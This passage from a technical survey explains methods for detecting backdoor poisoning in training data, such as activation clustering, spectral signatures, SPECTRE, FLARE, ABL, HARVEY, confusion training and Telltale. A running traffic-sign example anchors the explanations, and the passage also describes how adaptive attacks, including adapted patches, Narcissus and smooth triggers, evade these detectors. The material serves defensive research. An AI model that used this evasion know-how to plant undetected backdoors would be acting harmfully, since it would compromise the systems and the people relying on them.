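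The check would add only modestly to a nightly pipeline's computing time, because computing the DINOv2 representations took about 8% as long as training the network and would be needed only once for each new photograph. The evidence comes from only one dataset and one network design. DINOv2 also represents pictures like those in CIFAR-10 unusually well, and Dey and Islam did not test medical scans or satellite images, where similar pictures may not have similar representations. A check of this sort would probably catch many of the stop signs labelled "speed limit", but there would be no reason for it to flag a real speed limit sign with a yellow square and the correct label.

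## Finding poison in a helper model's representations

Dey and Islam's label checks worked best with a network that had never seen the false labels. Other detectors instead train a helper model on the suspect data, so that it learns the backdoor, and then look for traces of the backdoor in the model's representations. These detectors need only the finished helper model, while those in the next section follow its training over time.

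Suppose the sign company trains a helper model on Tuesday's 6,000 training photographs. About 1,200 show real speed limit signs, and 60 show the attacker's stop signs, falsely labelled as speed limits. The helper model classifies all 1,260 as speed limits, but it relies on the shape and numbers in the real signs and on the yellow square in the poisoned ones. Some inner layer has to respond to the square, so the 60 poisoned photographs get representations that resemble each other and differ from those of the real speed limit signs. For each label, the detector checks whether the samples' representations form one group or two.

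### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split every class in two and then ask whether one of the halves is poison:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record each sample's representation in the last inner layer and sort the samples by class.
3. Reduce each representation to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which finds combinations of features that vary independently of one another.
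4. Split each class with 2-means. This algorithm picks two centres, assigns every sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is the hardest because 2-means returns two groups even for a clean class. The quickest test compares the sizes of the two groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group held almost exactly 15% of the samples, while clean classes split more evenly, with the most uneven split at 70 to 30. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples lie to their own group than to the other. The score was 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones, so no threshold separated them perfectly.

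The most reliable test was exclusionary reclassification, which trains a new model without the suspect group and then uses it to classify that group:

score = samples that receive their given label / samples that receive the most common other label

If the new model classifies 57 of the 60 excluded photographs as stop signs and 2 as speed limits, the score is 2/57, or about 0.04. Chen and colleagues treat any score below 1 as a sign of poison. In their tests, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5. But each suspect group requires another training run, and the sign company has 40 classes. The test may also miss clean-label poison, since a model that was never trained on those samples could well assign them the same labels.

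Chen and colleagues repeated the sticker attack of Gu and colleagues on US traffic signs. Their method found all the poison when it made up 15% or 33% of the class. With 10% or less, they could not plant the backdoor. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 59% when they clustered the raw pixels. It also found every poisoned film review in a test where the backdoor trigger was an odd signature at the end of the text. The method still worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, probably because the network did not need to learn the differences between them.

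Those are large shares of a class. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) poisoned only 150 images in CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000. Activation clustering found all the poisoned images when the trigger was a simple patch, but none when it was a faint pattern blended across the picture. Against three other attacks, it found about a third of the poisoned images on average over three runs, which suggests that it worked in one run and failed in the other two.

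### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the representations of a class vary most, and score each sample by how far it lies along that direction:

1. Train a helper model on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute the average representation r̄ and subtract it from every sample's representation rᵢ.
3. Put the results in a matrix, one row per sample, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, with length 1, along which the samples spread most.
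4. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the guessed number of poisoned ones, and train a new model from scratch.

Squaring matters because v and −v are equally valid singular vectors, and the poison may lie on either side of the average. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which adapts the method to training spread across many participants, uses the unsquared projection and flags unusually high values. As written, that rule would miss poison whenever the computed vector pointed away from it.

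To see when the method works, suppose that a share e of a class is poisoned and that the poisoned group lies a distance d from the clean one. The class average shifts towards the poison by ed. Clean samples then lie ed from the average and poisoned samples lie (1 − e)d from it, which adds this much variance in that direction:

(1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)² = e(1 − e)d²

Now let the clean samples have a variance of 1 in this direction, and let the poison lie 10 standard deviations away.

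| Share of the class, e | Poisoned samples in a class of 5,000 | Added variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Clean data also contains groups. Suppose 20% of the speed limit signs are electronic and lie 3 standard deviations from the others in another direction. By the same formula, they add 0.2 × 0.8 × 9 = 1.44 to the variance in that direction, for a total of 2.44. When 5% of the class is poisoned, v points towards the poison. At 1% or 0.1%, v points towards the electronic signs, so the filter removes those instead, even though the poisoned photographs are still 10 standard deviations from the clean ones.

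Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/e, where e is the poisoned fraction and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the data is poisoned and 77σ when 0.1% is. The method can also succeed at shorter distances.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 added 250 or 500 pictures from another class, each marked with a single pixel or a small X or L. Across 18 backdoors, the filter removed 97% of the poison when they added 250 pictures and 99.8% when they added 500. In the worst case it left 57 of 250 in place, but the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels, where the trigger is too small a part of the picture to stand out.

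The algorithm's precision was low by design. With a guess of 250, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poison, so precision is at most 7%. Researchers still use the method outside image recognition. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models of program code, against attacks that always succeeded even at a poison rate of 1%.

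### SPECTRE and robust statistics

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tried to recover the signal at low poison counts by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them until the clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example with 1% poison, whitening would shrink the variance caused by the electronic signs from 2.44 to 1 and leave the variance in the poison direction at 1.99, so the poison would stand out again.

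This requires the covariance of the clean data, meaning its variances in all directions, but the operator has only the mixed data. The ordinary covariance of the mixed data includes the poison's contribution, so whitening with it would also shrink the 1.99 to 1 and erase the peak. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which limits the influence of a small share of corrupted samples. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes a simpler robust procedure for estimating an average. It finds the direction with the largest variance, discards the samples furthest out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance.

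SPECTRE first projects the representations of the suspect class onto the k directions in which they vary most. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance robustly, whitens all the samples and gives each whitened sample h the score:

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(4(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here Σ is the covariance of all the whitened samples, I is the identity matrix, which Σ would equal if the variance were 1 in every direction, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. A direction with a variance of 1 gets a weight of 1, and the direction with the largest variance gets exp(4), or about 55. The score therefore gives more weight to high-variance directions without relying on only one.

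That helps when an attacker divides the poisoned pictures into groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and combines the pixels when the model is in use. With two such pixels and 250 poisoned pictures, scoring by the top direction alone missed 97 of the pictures, while SPECTRE's score missed 30.

The table gives the attack success rate in tests on CIFAR-10, where the attacker labelled altered pictures of trucks as deer.

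| Backdoor trigger and poison count | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel, 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes, 250 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 0.1% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, filtering by spectral signatures made the attack more successful, because the filter removed clean pictures of deer and left the poison. The filter also failed with 250 poisoned pictures, in contrast to the results of Tran and colleagues, so its performance at that count evidently depends on the particular backdoor. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned picture in nine tests with clean-label poison, while spectral signatures found all of the poison in only two.

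The theory behind the robust estimate does not explain these results. It assumes that the clean data follows a normal distribution and requires on the order of k²/e² samples. With e = 5%, the full representation (k = 4,096) would require about 6.7 billion samples. Even k = 20 would require 160,000, while a class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000. The evidence for SPECTRE is therefore experimental, and the experiments supplied it with the true number of poisoned examples.

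Choosing k also takes a lot of computation. A small k can leave out the direction that contains the poison, while a large one makes the covariance estimate unreliable. One clean-label attack required a k of 55 or less, and one pixel attack required at least 85. Hayase and colleagues therefore try many values for every class and keep the combination of class and k with the highest average score. This picked the right class in every test where the attack succeeded more than a third of the time. For the sign company, trying 100 values for each of 40 classes would take 4,000 rounds of estimation a night. The procedure also returns only one class, so it would miss one if an attacker targeted two.

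### When poisoned and clean samples do not separate

All three methods assume separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples of a class form distinct groups in the representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes spectral signatures as best suited to backdoors that create a direction shared by the poisoned samples and absent from the clean ones, but a backdoor need not create one. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported that spectral signatures missed all the poison for most pairs of classes, apparently because the poisoned and clean samples overlapped.

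Qi and colleagues set out to remove the separation by poisoning the data, without access to the training process. In the running example, their attacker would upload two sets of photographs with faint yellow marks, one labelled "speed limit" and the other labelled correctly. The mark alone would no longer predict the label, so the model would have to combine it with other features of the picture. The correctly labelled photographs weaken the backdoor, like the honest driver's picture of a stop sign with a sticker, so the attacker compensates with a much stronger mark when the model is in use. The marks also vary between training photographs, which scatters the photographs' representations.

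Qi and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10, one with a pattern blended across the picture and one with small patches. Each version had 150 falsely labelled pictures. The blended version also had 150 correctly labelled ones, and the patch version had 300. The table gives recall on the falsely labelled pictures, and the last column shows the share of clean data each detector removed when the dataset contained no poison.

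| Detector | Ordinary patch | Adapted pattern | Adapted patches | Clean data lost, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 6.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The attack with patches still succeeded 94.8% of the time after SPECTRE filtered the data, compared with 97.5% without a filter. Robust statistics can't solve this problem. Whitening reveals a distant group hidden by other variation, but here the distance itself has shrunk, and halving the distance d cuts the added variance to a quarter.

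The result shows that separability is not a safe assumption, although some separation remained when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to fit the best possible boundary. The attack also became much easier to detect when the poison count reached 1,000. For the blended pattern, the attack success rate fell from 89% with no correctly labelled pictures to 57% with 450.

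The attack also still depends on false labels, which the DINOv2 check in the previous section might expose.

### Combining layers: FLARE

Activation clustering uses only the last inner layer. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoned and clean samples sometimes separate in earlier layers instead, and that the best layer depends on the attack. This was clearest when the attacker used many target labels, for example by moving the label of every poisoned picture to the next class or choosing a wrong label at random. Activation clustering found less than 1% of the poison in each of 14 attacks of these two kinds.

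FLARE therefore collects evidence from every layer. An image network's layers contain feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly one learned feature appears in each part of the picture. From each map, FLARE takes the value that is most unusual for that map, whether high or low, and joins these values into one long vector per sample. It reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions and runs a clustering algorithm that requires denser and denser groups. A group's stability is the difference between the density at which it first appears and the density at which it breaks up:

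stability = density at break-up − density at first appearance

Poisoned samples share a backdoor trigger, so they tend to form a compact, highly stable cluster. FLARE clusters the whole dataset without first sorting it by label. Because the last layers separate the clean classes, it excludes those layers one by one until the clean data forms one cluster. It then splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one as poisoned.

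On CIFAR-10, FLARE had a recall of at least 95.8% against 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% against the other, with a false positive rate of at most 0.27%. These tests used a poison rate of 10%, or 5,000 pictures. Hou and colleagues also tested five attacks at lower rates and found little change down to 2%. But the sign company's poison rate is 1%, or 60 of its 6,000 photographs.

Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE against Qi and colleagues' adapted patches. FLARE found 92% of the poisoned pictures and flagged 1% of the clean ones, but the poison rate was again 10%. Qi and colleagues had used 150 poisoned pictures and reported that their attack lost much of its stealth at 1,000. FLARE was therefore tested on a much easier version of the attack, so we can infer little about how well it would detect the original.

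Training the network took 1,365 seconds, and extracting and clustering the features took another 180. Hou and colleagues don't count the training as added time, since any pipeline has to train a model anyway. But a model that has learned from poison has to be retrained or repaired, so the training does add time when the data is poisoned. FLARE is also sensitive to one setting, the stability that the clean data must reach before the algorithm stops leaving out layers. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked well, but at 0.04 the detector flagged 34% of the clean pictures in a clean-label test. An operator who doesn't know which samples are poisoned might not notice the mistake. A later section gives these detectors' scores in a 2026 comparison.

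### Class sizes and the guessed poison rate

Detectors that work class by class depend on the poison's share of a class, which an attacker can lower by choosing a common label. The 60 poisoned photographs make up 4.8% of Tuesday's speed limit class. If the company trains on the past 30 days, the class has about 36,000 clean photographs and the share falls to 0.17%. If the poison is still 10 standard deviations away, the variance it adds drops from about 4.5 to 0.17. Examining each night's batch separately avoids this dilution, but a helper model trained on only 6,000 photographs may learn too little to produce useful representations.

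Rare signs cause the opposite problem. If the company guesses that each class contains 60 poisoned photographs, spectral signatures will remove 90 from each, and a sign with only 50 photographs will disappear from the training data. Removing a fixed percentage instead would protect the rare sign but leave most of the poison in place if an attacker had concentrated on that sign. SPECTRE has a further difficulty with small classes, because 50 photographs show no variation in some directions of a 60-feature space and so cannot determine the covariance of the features.

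Small groups within a class can also look like poison. If 10% of speed limit signs are electronic, activation clustering may put them in a group of their own, and a rule that flags any group smaller than 15% of the class would flag them. Exclusionary reclassification could clear them, provided the new model still classifies electronic signs as speed limit signs after training without any.

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both need a guess of how many samples are poisoned. If the company guesses 20 when there are 60, either method removes 30 photographs from the speed limit class and leaves at least 30 poisoned ones. If it guesses 200, the method removes 300, at least 240 of them clean. SPECTRE also uses the guess in its robust estimate. Activation clustering doesn't need a guess if the company does the extra computation for exclusionary reclassification, and FLARE needs only its stability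 threshold.

A high guess is especially wasteful in a nightly pipeline, since most batches probably contain no poison. In the test by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures removed 15% of a clean dataset, which corresponds to a guess of 500 poisoned pictures in every class. At that rate, the sign company would discard 900 of its 6,000 training photographs on a night without an attack. Activation clustering removed nothing from the same clean dataset, and FLARE flagged 0.01% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures in its own tests. A detector that removes little or nothing from clean batches suits nightly use better, even if it misses some attacks that a stricter filter would catch.

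## Finding poison by how samples are learned

Activation clustering and similar methods examine a helper model after it has been trained, but the training process also provides evidence of poisoning. Some detectors measure how much a single sample changes the model. Others record how quickly a model learns each sample, or alter the training so that only the poisoned samples remain easy to learn.

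### Training with and without a sample

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) for spam filters in 2008. It trains one model with a sample and one without it, then compares their accuracy on trusted data:

impact(x) = accuracy with x − accuracy without x

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) rejects a training sample if adding it lowers a model's accuracy enough. Suppose a spam filter trained on a small set of emails sorts 45 of 50 trusted emails correctly, but only 38 after also training on a new email. The new email contains thousands of everyday words and is labeled "spam", so the filter now mistakes normal messages for spam. RONI uses small training sets because one email has little effect on a large one, and it averages the result over several sets.

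To use RONI, the sign company would need a training run for each of Tuesday's 6,000 training photographs. RONI would still miss the backdoor, because it measures accuracy on photographs without yellow squares and because removing one of the 60 poisoned photographs leaves 59 others that create the same backdoor.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a sample without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. For a model trained on n samples, removing sample z changes the loss on a trusted sample v by about:

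change in L(v) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of weight change that would raise the loss on z fastest. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how that loss curves around the current weights. A negative result means the model would do better on v without z, which makes z suspicious.

The factor (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z) is the predicted change in the weights. It is accurate for a very simple model. Suppose a model's only weight is the average of 100 payments, which is €60. If one payment is €360, the formula predicts that removing it lowers the average by €3.00. The actual decrease is €3.03.

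The estimate is much less reliable for neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing a sample shifts this minimum only slightly. But training often stops elsewhere, and a network's loss has many minima. The Hessian for ResNet-18, a common image network with 11.2 million weights, also has about 125 trillion entries, so practical methods only approximate the product of its inverse and a vector.

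Influence functions share RONI's weakness against groups of similar samples. They also need a trusted sample on which the backdoor does harm. If a driver reports that the model misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the company could use a photograph of that sign as v and look for the training samples responsible. Even then, a network that has learned the poison well has almost no loss on the poisoned samples, so the gradient ∇L(z) is very small and the estimated effect is unreliable.

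### Samples that a model learns too quickly

A very low loss can be a sign of poison. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and recorded the average loss after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). The loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger such as a yellow square is easier to learn because it is one simple pattern, while a real speed limit sign looks different from every angle and in every light. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this fast drop in loss, because a pattern that is hard to learn gives a weak backdoor or requires more poison.

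Li and colleagues found that simply removing the images with the lowest loss after about five epochs is ineffective. Poisoned images have a low loss on average, but some have a high loss and are missed, and certain attacks still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Filtering later doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too.

Their method, ABL, therefore holds back the learning of clean images. It trains with a modified loss, where ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on sample i and γ is 0.5:

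L = average over i of sign(ℓᵢ − γ) · ℓᵢ

While a sample's loss ℓᵢ is above 0.5, the model learns the sample normally. Below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the sample's label a probability of about 61%. Clean images tend to stay near or above this level, while poisoned images fall well below it because the model learns them so fast.

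After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It isolates only 500 images from a dataset with 5,000 poisoned ones, so recall can't exceed 10%. These are enough for ABL to make the model unlearn the backdoor, which it does by raising the model's loss on them. Across ten attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%.

To delete the poison from its store, a pipeline needs much higher recall. In a test with a simple patch, Li and colleagues isolated 20% of the images, discarded them and trained a new model. Attack success fell from 100% to 11.2%, but at least half of the 10,000 discarded images were clean.

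### A deliberately strengthened backdoor

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) explains why no fixed loss threshold cleanly separates the poisoned images in such data from the clean ones. After ordinary training, some clean images have losses as low as those of poisoned images, so removing every image below a threshold discards clean images unless the threshold is so low that it leaves poison in the data. The images with the very lowest losses are mostly poisoned, so the paper's proposed method, HARVEY, uses them to train a helper model that learns the backdoor thoroughly and little else.

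HARVEY measures how well the model fits a sample with the reverse cross-entropy, where p is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label and C is a constant:

RCE = C × (1 − p)

Ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p, has no upper limit, but RCE always lies between 0 and C. HARVEY treats a sample as suspicious if its RCE is below C/2, which means that p is above one half. This is also a fixed threshold, but HARVEY applies it only after training has pushed the two groups apart:

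1. Train a model for 20 epochs and put the half of the data with the lowest RCE into a suspicious set.
2. Start a new helper model. Train it for 10 epochs on the suspicious set, then for one epoch that raises its loss on the remaining data.
3. Split the whole dataset at C/2 and use the half of the suspicious samples with the lowest RCE for the next round. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 rounds.
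4. Re-examine the suspicious samples with the helper model from the first round and return those with a high RCE to the clean data.
5. Train the final model on the clean data.

Step 4 is necessary because the last helper model is heavily biased towards the attacker's label. In the running example, it would also give a low RCE to most clean photographs of speed limit signs. The helper model from the first round is less biased and still separates poisoned samples from clean ones.

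Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks, mostly at a poison rate of 10%. With ResNets, HARVEY had an average recall of at least 99.7% on CIFAR-10, on a set of German traffic signs and on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs. The average attack success rate fell from over 99% to below 1%, and average accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of a model trained without a defence. Precision was lower, averaging 66% on CIFAR-10, 88% on the traffic signs and 91% on Tiny-ImageNet. Against a simple patch on CIFAR-10, HARVEY discarded about 4,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones.

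Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also works at lower poison rates, but the sign company's rate of 1% would still make the first step harder. Even if the suspicious set contained all 60 poisoned photographs, they would make up only 2% of it, compared with up to 20% in the main tests.

In another test, the attacker put many copies of one clean image into the data so that the helper model would learn the copies instead of the backdoor. Attack success stayed below 3%, but HARVEY removed more clean images and accuracy was only 88% to 92%. A faulty app that uploads one photograph thousands of times could cause the same problem, which is a good reason to remove duplicates first.

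### Confusion training

A defender can also make clean samples nearly impossible to learn. Qi, Xie and colleagues call this confusion training in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). It requires a small set of trusted images without backdoor triggers, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. These images need no labels, because a model trained on the suspect data can label them accurately enough.

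Training then continues from that model. Each step combines some suspect images, which keep their given labels, with some trusted images, which receive random wrong labels:

loss = [ ℓ(suspect images, given labels) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(trusted images, wrong labels) ] / λ

The weight λ is above 2, so the wrong labels count for more than the given ones. In the running example, a trusted photograph of a stop sign might be labelled "no entry" at one step and "roundabout" at the next. The labels keep changing so that the model can't memorise them. The model gradually loses the connection between a sign's appearance and its label, but it keeps the connection between the yellow square and "speed limit" because none of the trusted photographs shows the square. The filter then flags every sample whose given label the model still predicts.

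Qi and colleagues repeat this for several rounds. After each round, they drop the samples with the highest loss, which raises the share of poison in what remains. To reduce false alarms, they flag samples only in classes that appear to contain two groups.

Confusion training found at least 96.0% of the poisoned images in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and at least 94.2% in each of nine attacks on German traffic signs, and it wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of clean images. SPECTRE found none of the poison in four of the nine traffic sign tests. On traffic signs without poison, confusion training flagged 3.3% of the images. At that rate, it would flag about 200 of the sign company's 6,000 images on a night without an attack.

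These tests weaken the earlier evidence against SPECTRE, which found 90% of the samples with the adapted blended pattern here, compared with 7% in the previous section. Qi and colleagues show that such poison separates from clean data much more clearly in a network with 11.2 million weights than in one with 270,000, so the choice of helper model may explain the difference.

### Isolated gradients

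EPIC, the method in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, needs no trusted data and is best suited to targeted clean-label attacks. For example, an altered photograph of a speed limit sign must push the weights in a different direction from ordinary photographs of speed limit signs to make the model misread one chosen stop sign. EPIC looks for such samples by comparing gradients, which it approximates from the network's last layer.

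EPIC first picks central samples, then assigns every other sample to the central sample with the most similar gradient. If a central sample has no others assigned to it, its gradient is isolated, and EPIC drops the sample from the rest of training. EPIC repeats the check as training continues because the gradients change with the weights.

The 60 stop signs in the running example would probably pass the check. They share a pattern and a false label, so their gradients should be similar and none would be isolated. A photograph of a rare sign might fail. Han and colleagues warn that filters like this, which work without verified samples, tend to discard a lot of clean data. A later section compares EPIC and confusion training with other filters.

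### When poison is learned slowly

A filter that detects poison by its low loss fails if the poison is as hard to learn as difficult clean samples. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, shows two such cases on CIFAR-10.

In the first attack, the backdoor works on images from only one class. Aeroplanes with a white square are labelled "automobile", but images of other classes with the square keep their correct labels. As with the adapted patterns in the previous section, the square alone no longer predicts the label, and the loss was often higher on the poisoned images than on the clean ones.

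The second is Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose backdoor trigger imitates features of the attacker's chosen class. It reached a 98% attack success rate with only 25 poisoned images among 50,000, and the loss on those images was always higher than on clean ones.

Gao and colleagues therefore ignore whether the loss is high or low and examine how it changes over time. Their method, Telltale, has five steps:

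1. Train a network normally and record each sample's loss after every epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the loss on validation data levels off. In one test, this left epochs 93 to 120.
3. Compress each sample's remaining history with an autoencoder designed for sequences.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into waves of different frequencies.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and needs no fixed number of groups, so a clean dataset can form just one.

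For a sequence of n values ℓ₀ to ℓₙ₋₁, the Fourier transform computes:

Xₖ = Σₜ ℓₜ e^(−2πikt/n)

The size of Xₖ is the amplitude of wave k, and the angle of Xₖ is the phase, which shows where in its cycle the wave starts. The table applies the formula to two invented loss histories with the same average.

| Loss in four epochs | Average | Amplitude, wave of four epochs | Amplitude, wave of two epochs |
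|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0 |

Telltale applies the transform after compression, so the frequencies describe the compressed history and don't directly show how fast the loss on poison fluctuates. The transform still improves detection, since without it recall fell to 83% and the false positive rate rose to 40%.

Telltale uses only losses, so it also works on sound, text and tasks that predict a number instead of a class. In the age test below, the attacker changed the recorded age to 50 for every face with a white square.

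| Task | Poison rate | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, warped images | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor for one class | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 1% | 98.42% | 0.07% |
| Spoken commands | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
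| Film reviews | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Types of question | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Age from a photograph | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

These are strong results, but precision was only 7% in the Narcissus test, where Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images and flagged about 305 clean ones.

Gao and colleagues also compared Telltale with confusion training and ASSET. ASSET lowers a model's loss on trusted clean images, then raises it on the whole suspect dataset, so mainly the poisoned images end up with a high loss. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

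| Test on CIFAR-10 | Telltale | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 95.52%, 0.61% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 90.72%, 1.46% |
| Backdoor for one class | 97.55%, 0.45% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 73.38%, 37.52% |
| Adapted blended pattern | 95.33%, 1.97% | 93.45%, 4.90% | 65.34%, 24.61% |
| No poison | none to find, 1.24% | none to find, 6.59% | none to find, 37.02% |

Confusion training probably fails on Narcissus because the backdoor trigger resembles real features of the class, so the wrong labels disrupt both. The comparison comes from Telltale's developers and may understate how well rival methods perform. Qi and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 2.2% for confusion training on clean CIFAR-10 images, about a third of the rate in this comparison. Telltale's developers also claim in their abstract a recall of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in all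 tests, but the results on spoken digits and the adapted pattern contradict this.

Telltale can mistake hard clean samples for poison. In two of the tests, the trained network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged. For the sign company, such images might be blurred photographs or signs covered in snow. Gao and colleagues did not test Telltale against an attacker who deliberately gives poison a loss history like that of hard clean images.

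### Extra training and trusted data

The methods differ considerably in what they require from a pipeline.

| Method | Trusted data | Training needed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| RONI | Yes | At least one run per sample |
| Influence functions | Yes | One run, then an estimate for each sample |
| ABL | No | 20 epochs to isolate the poison |
| HARVEY | No | About one full run |
| Confusion training | A small clean set, without labels | One run, then several further rounds |
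| EPIC | No | None beyond the normal run |
| Telltale | No | One run that continues after the loss levels off |

On CIFAR-10, HARVEY took 0.95 hours including the final training, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training. Zhao and Wressnegger write that HARVEY is slightly faster than ABL, but they report a time of 0.56 hours for ABL. Telltale trained for 120 epochs in most of its CIFAR-10 tests and for 400 against Narcissus. Doubling the length of a nightly run may be acceptable, but a pipeline that barely finishes one run before the next begins would have to retrain less often.

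Comparing how quickly a model learns each sample is also harder in pipelines that warm-start, because last night's model already has a low loss on most clean photographs, and on tonight's poison if it has learned the same backdoor. To make the comparison, the company would have to train the helper model from scratch.

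## Searching for the backdoor trigger as a repeated pattern

A backdoor trigger has to recur across the poisoned samples for a model to learn it, so a detector can search for the pattern itself instead of its effects on a helper model's representations or losses. But the operator doesn't know what the pattern looks like, and clean data also contains many recurring patterns.

### Sharp edges in images

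Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, look for patches through the sharp changes in brightness they cause. They apply the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses and which describes an image as a sum of waves. For one row of N pixels with brightness values gₓ, the strength of wave k is, up to a constant:

Dₖ = Σₓ gₓ cos[π(x + ½)k / N]

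In a row of four pixels with brightness 100, 110, 120 and 130, the slowest wave (k = 1) has a strength of about 32 and the fastest (k = 3) about 2, ignoring the sign. If a patch raises the third pixel to 220, the slowest wave rises to 70 and the fastest to 90. Strong fast waves are unusual in natural photographs because brightness mostly changes gradually. Patches produce them through their hard edges, and blending in a second picture produces them by making neighbouring pixels less alike.

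The detector uses an image's spectrum to classify it as clean or poisoned. Training it requires clean images but no real poisoned ones, because Zeng and colleagues made substitutes by altering clean images with random rectangles, noise, shadows and faint copies of other pictures. Across three datasets and several backdoor triggers, it detected an average of 98.5% of the poisoned images. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported accuracy, given that half of each test set was clean.

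| Dataset | Recall, white square | Recall, blended picture | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 96.3% | 2.3% |
| German traffic signs | 92.6% | 99.4% | 12.1% |
| Faces | 96.9% | 100% | 1.4% |

At the rates for traffic signs, the sign company would find about 56 of its 60 poisoned photographs and flag about 720 clean ones. The detector also has to train on pictures similar to the ones it will check. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on German traffic signs, it flagged about 63% of the clean images. Further training on 100 clean signs and altered copies of them lowered this to 17%, but the share of blended pictures it caught fell from 96% to 46%.

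An attacker can design a trigger without sharp edges. Zeng and colleagues computed a smooth trigger by filtering out high frequencies at every step of its design, and it reached a 97% attack success rate with 10% of the training data poisoned. After further training on examples of this trigger, the detector correctly classified 82% of images in a test that used it. It also detected 89% of poisoned images with other smoothed triggers it had not seen. Later attacks, such as the one in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024), limit the visible change in both the image and its frequency spectrum. Frequency analysis is therefore a reasonable check for crude patches, but passing it is weak evidence that a batch is clean.

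### Pasting suspicious regions onto other images

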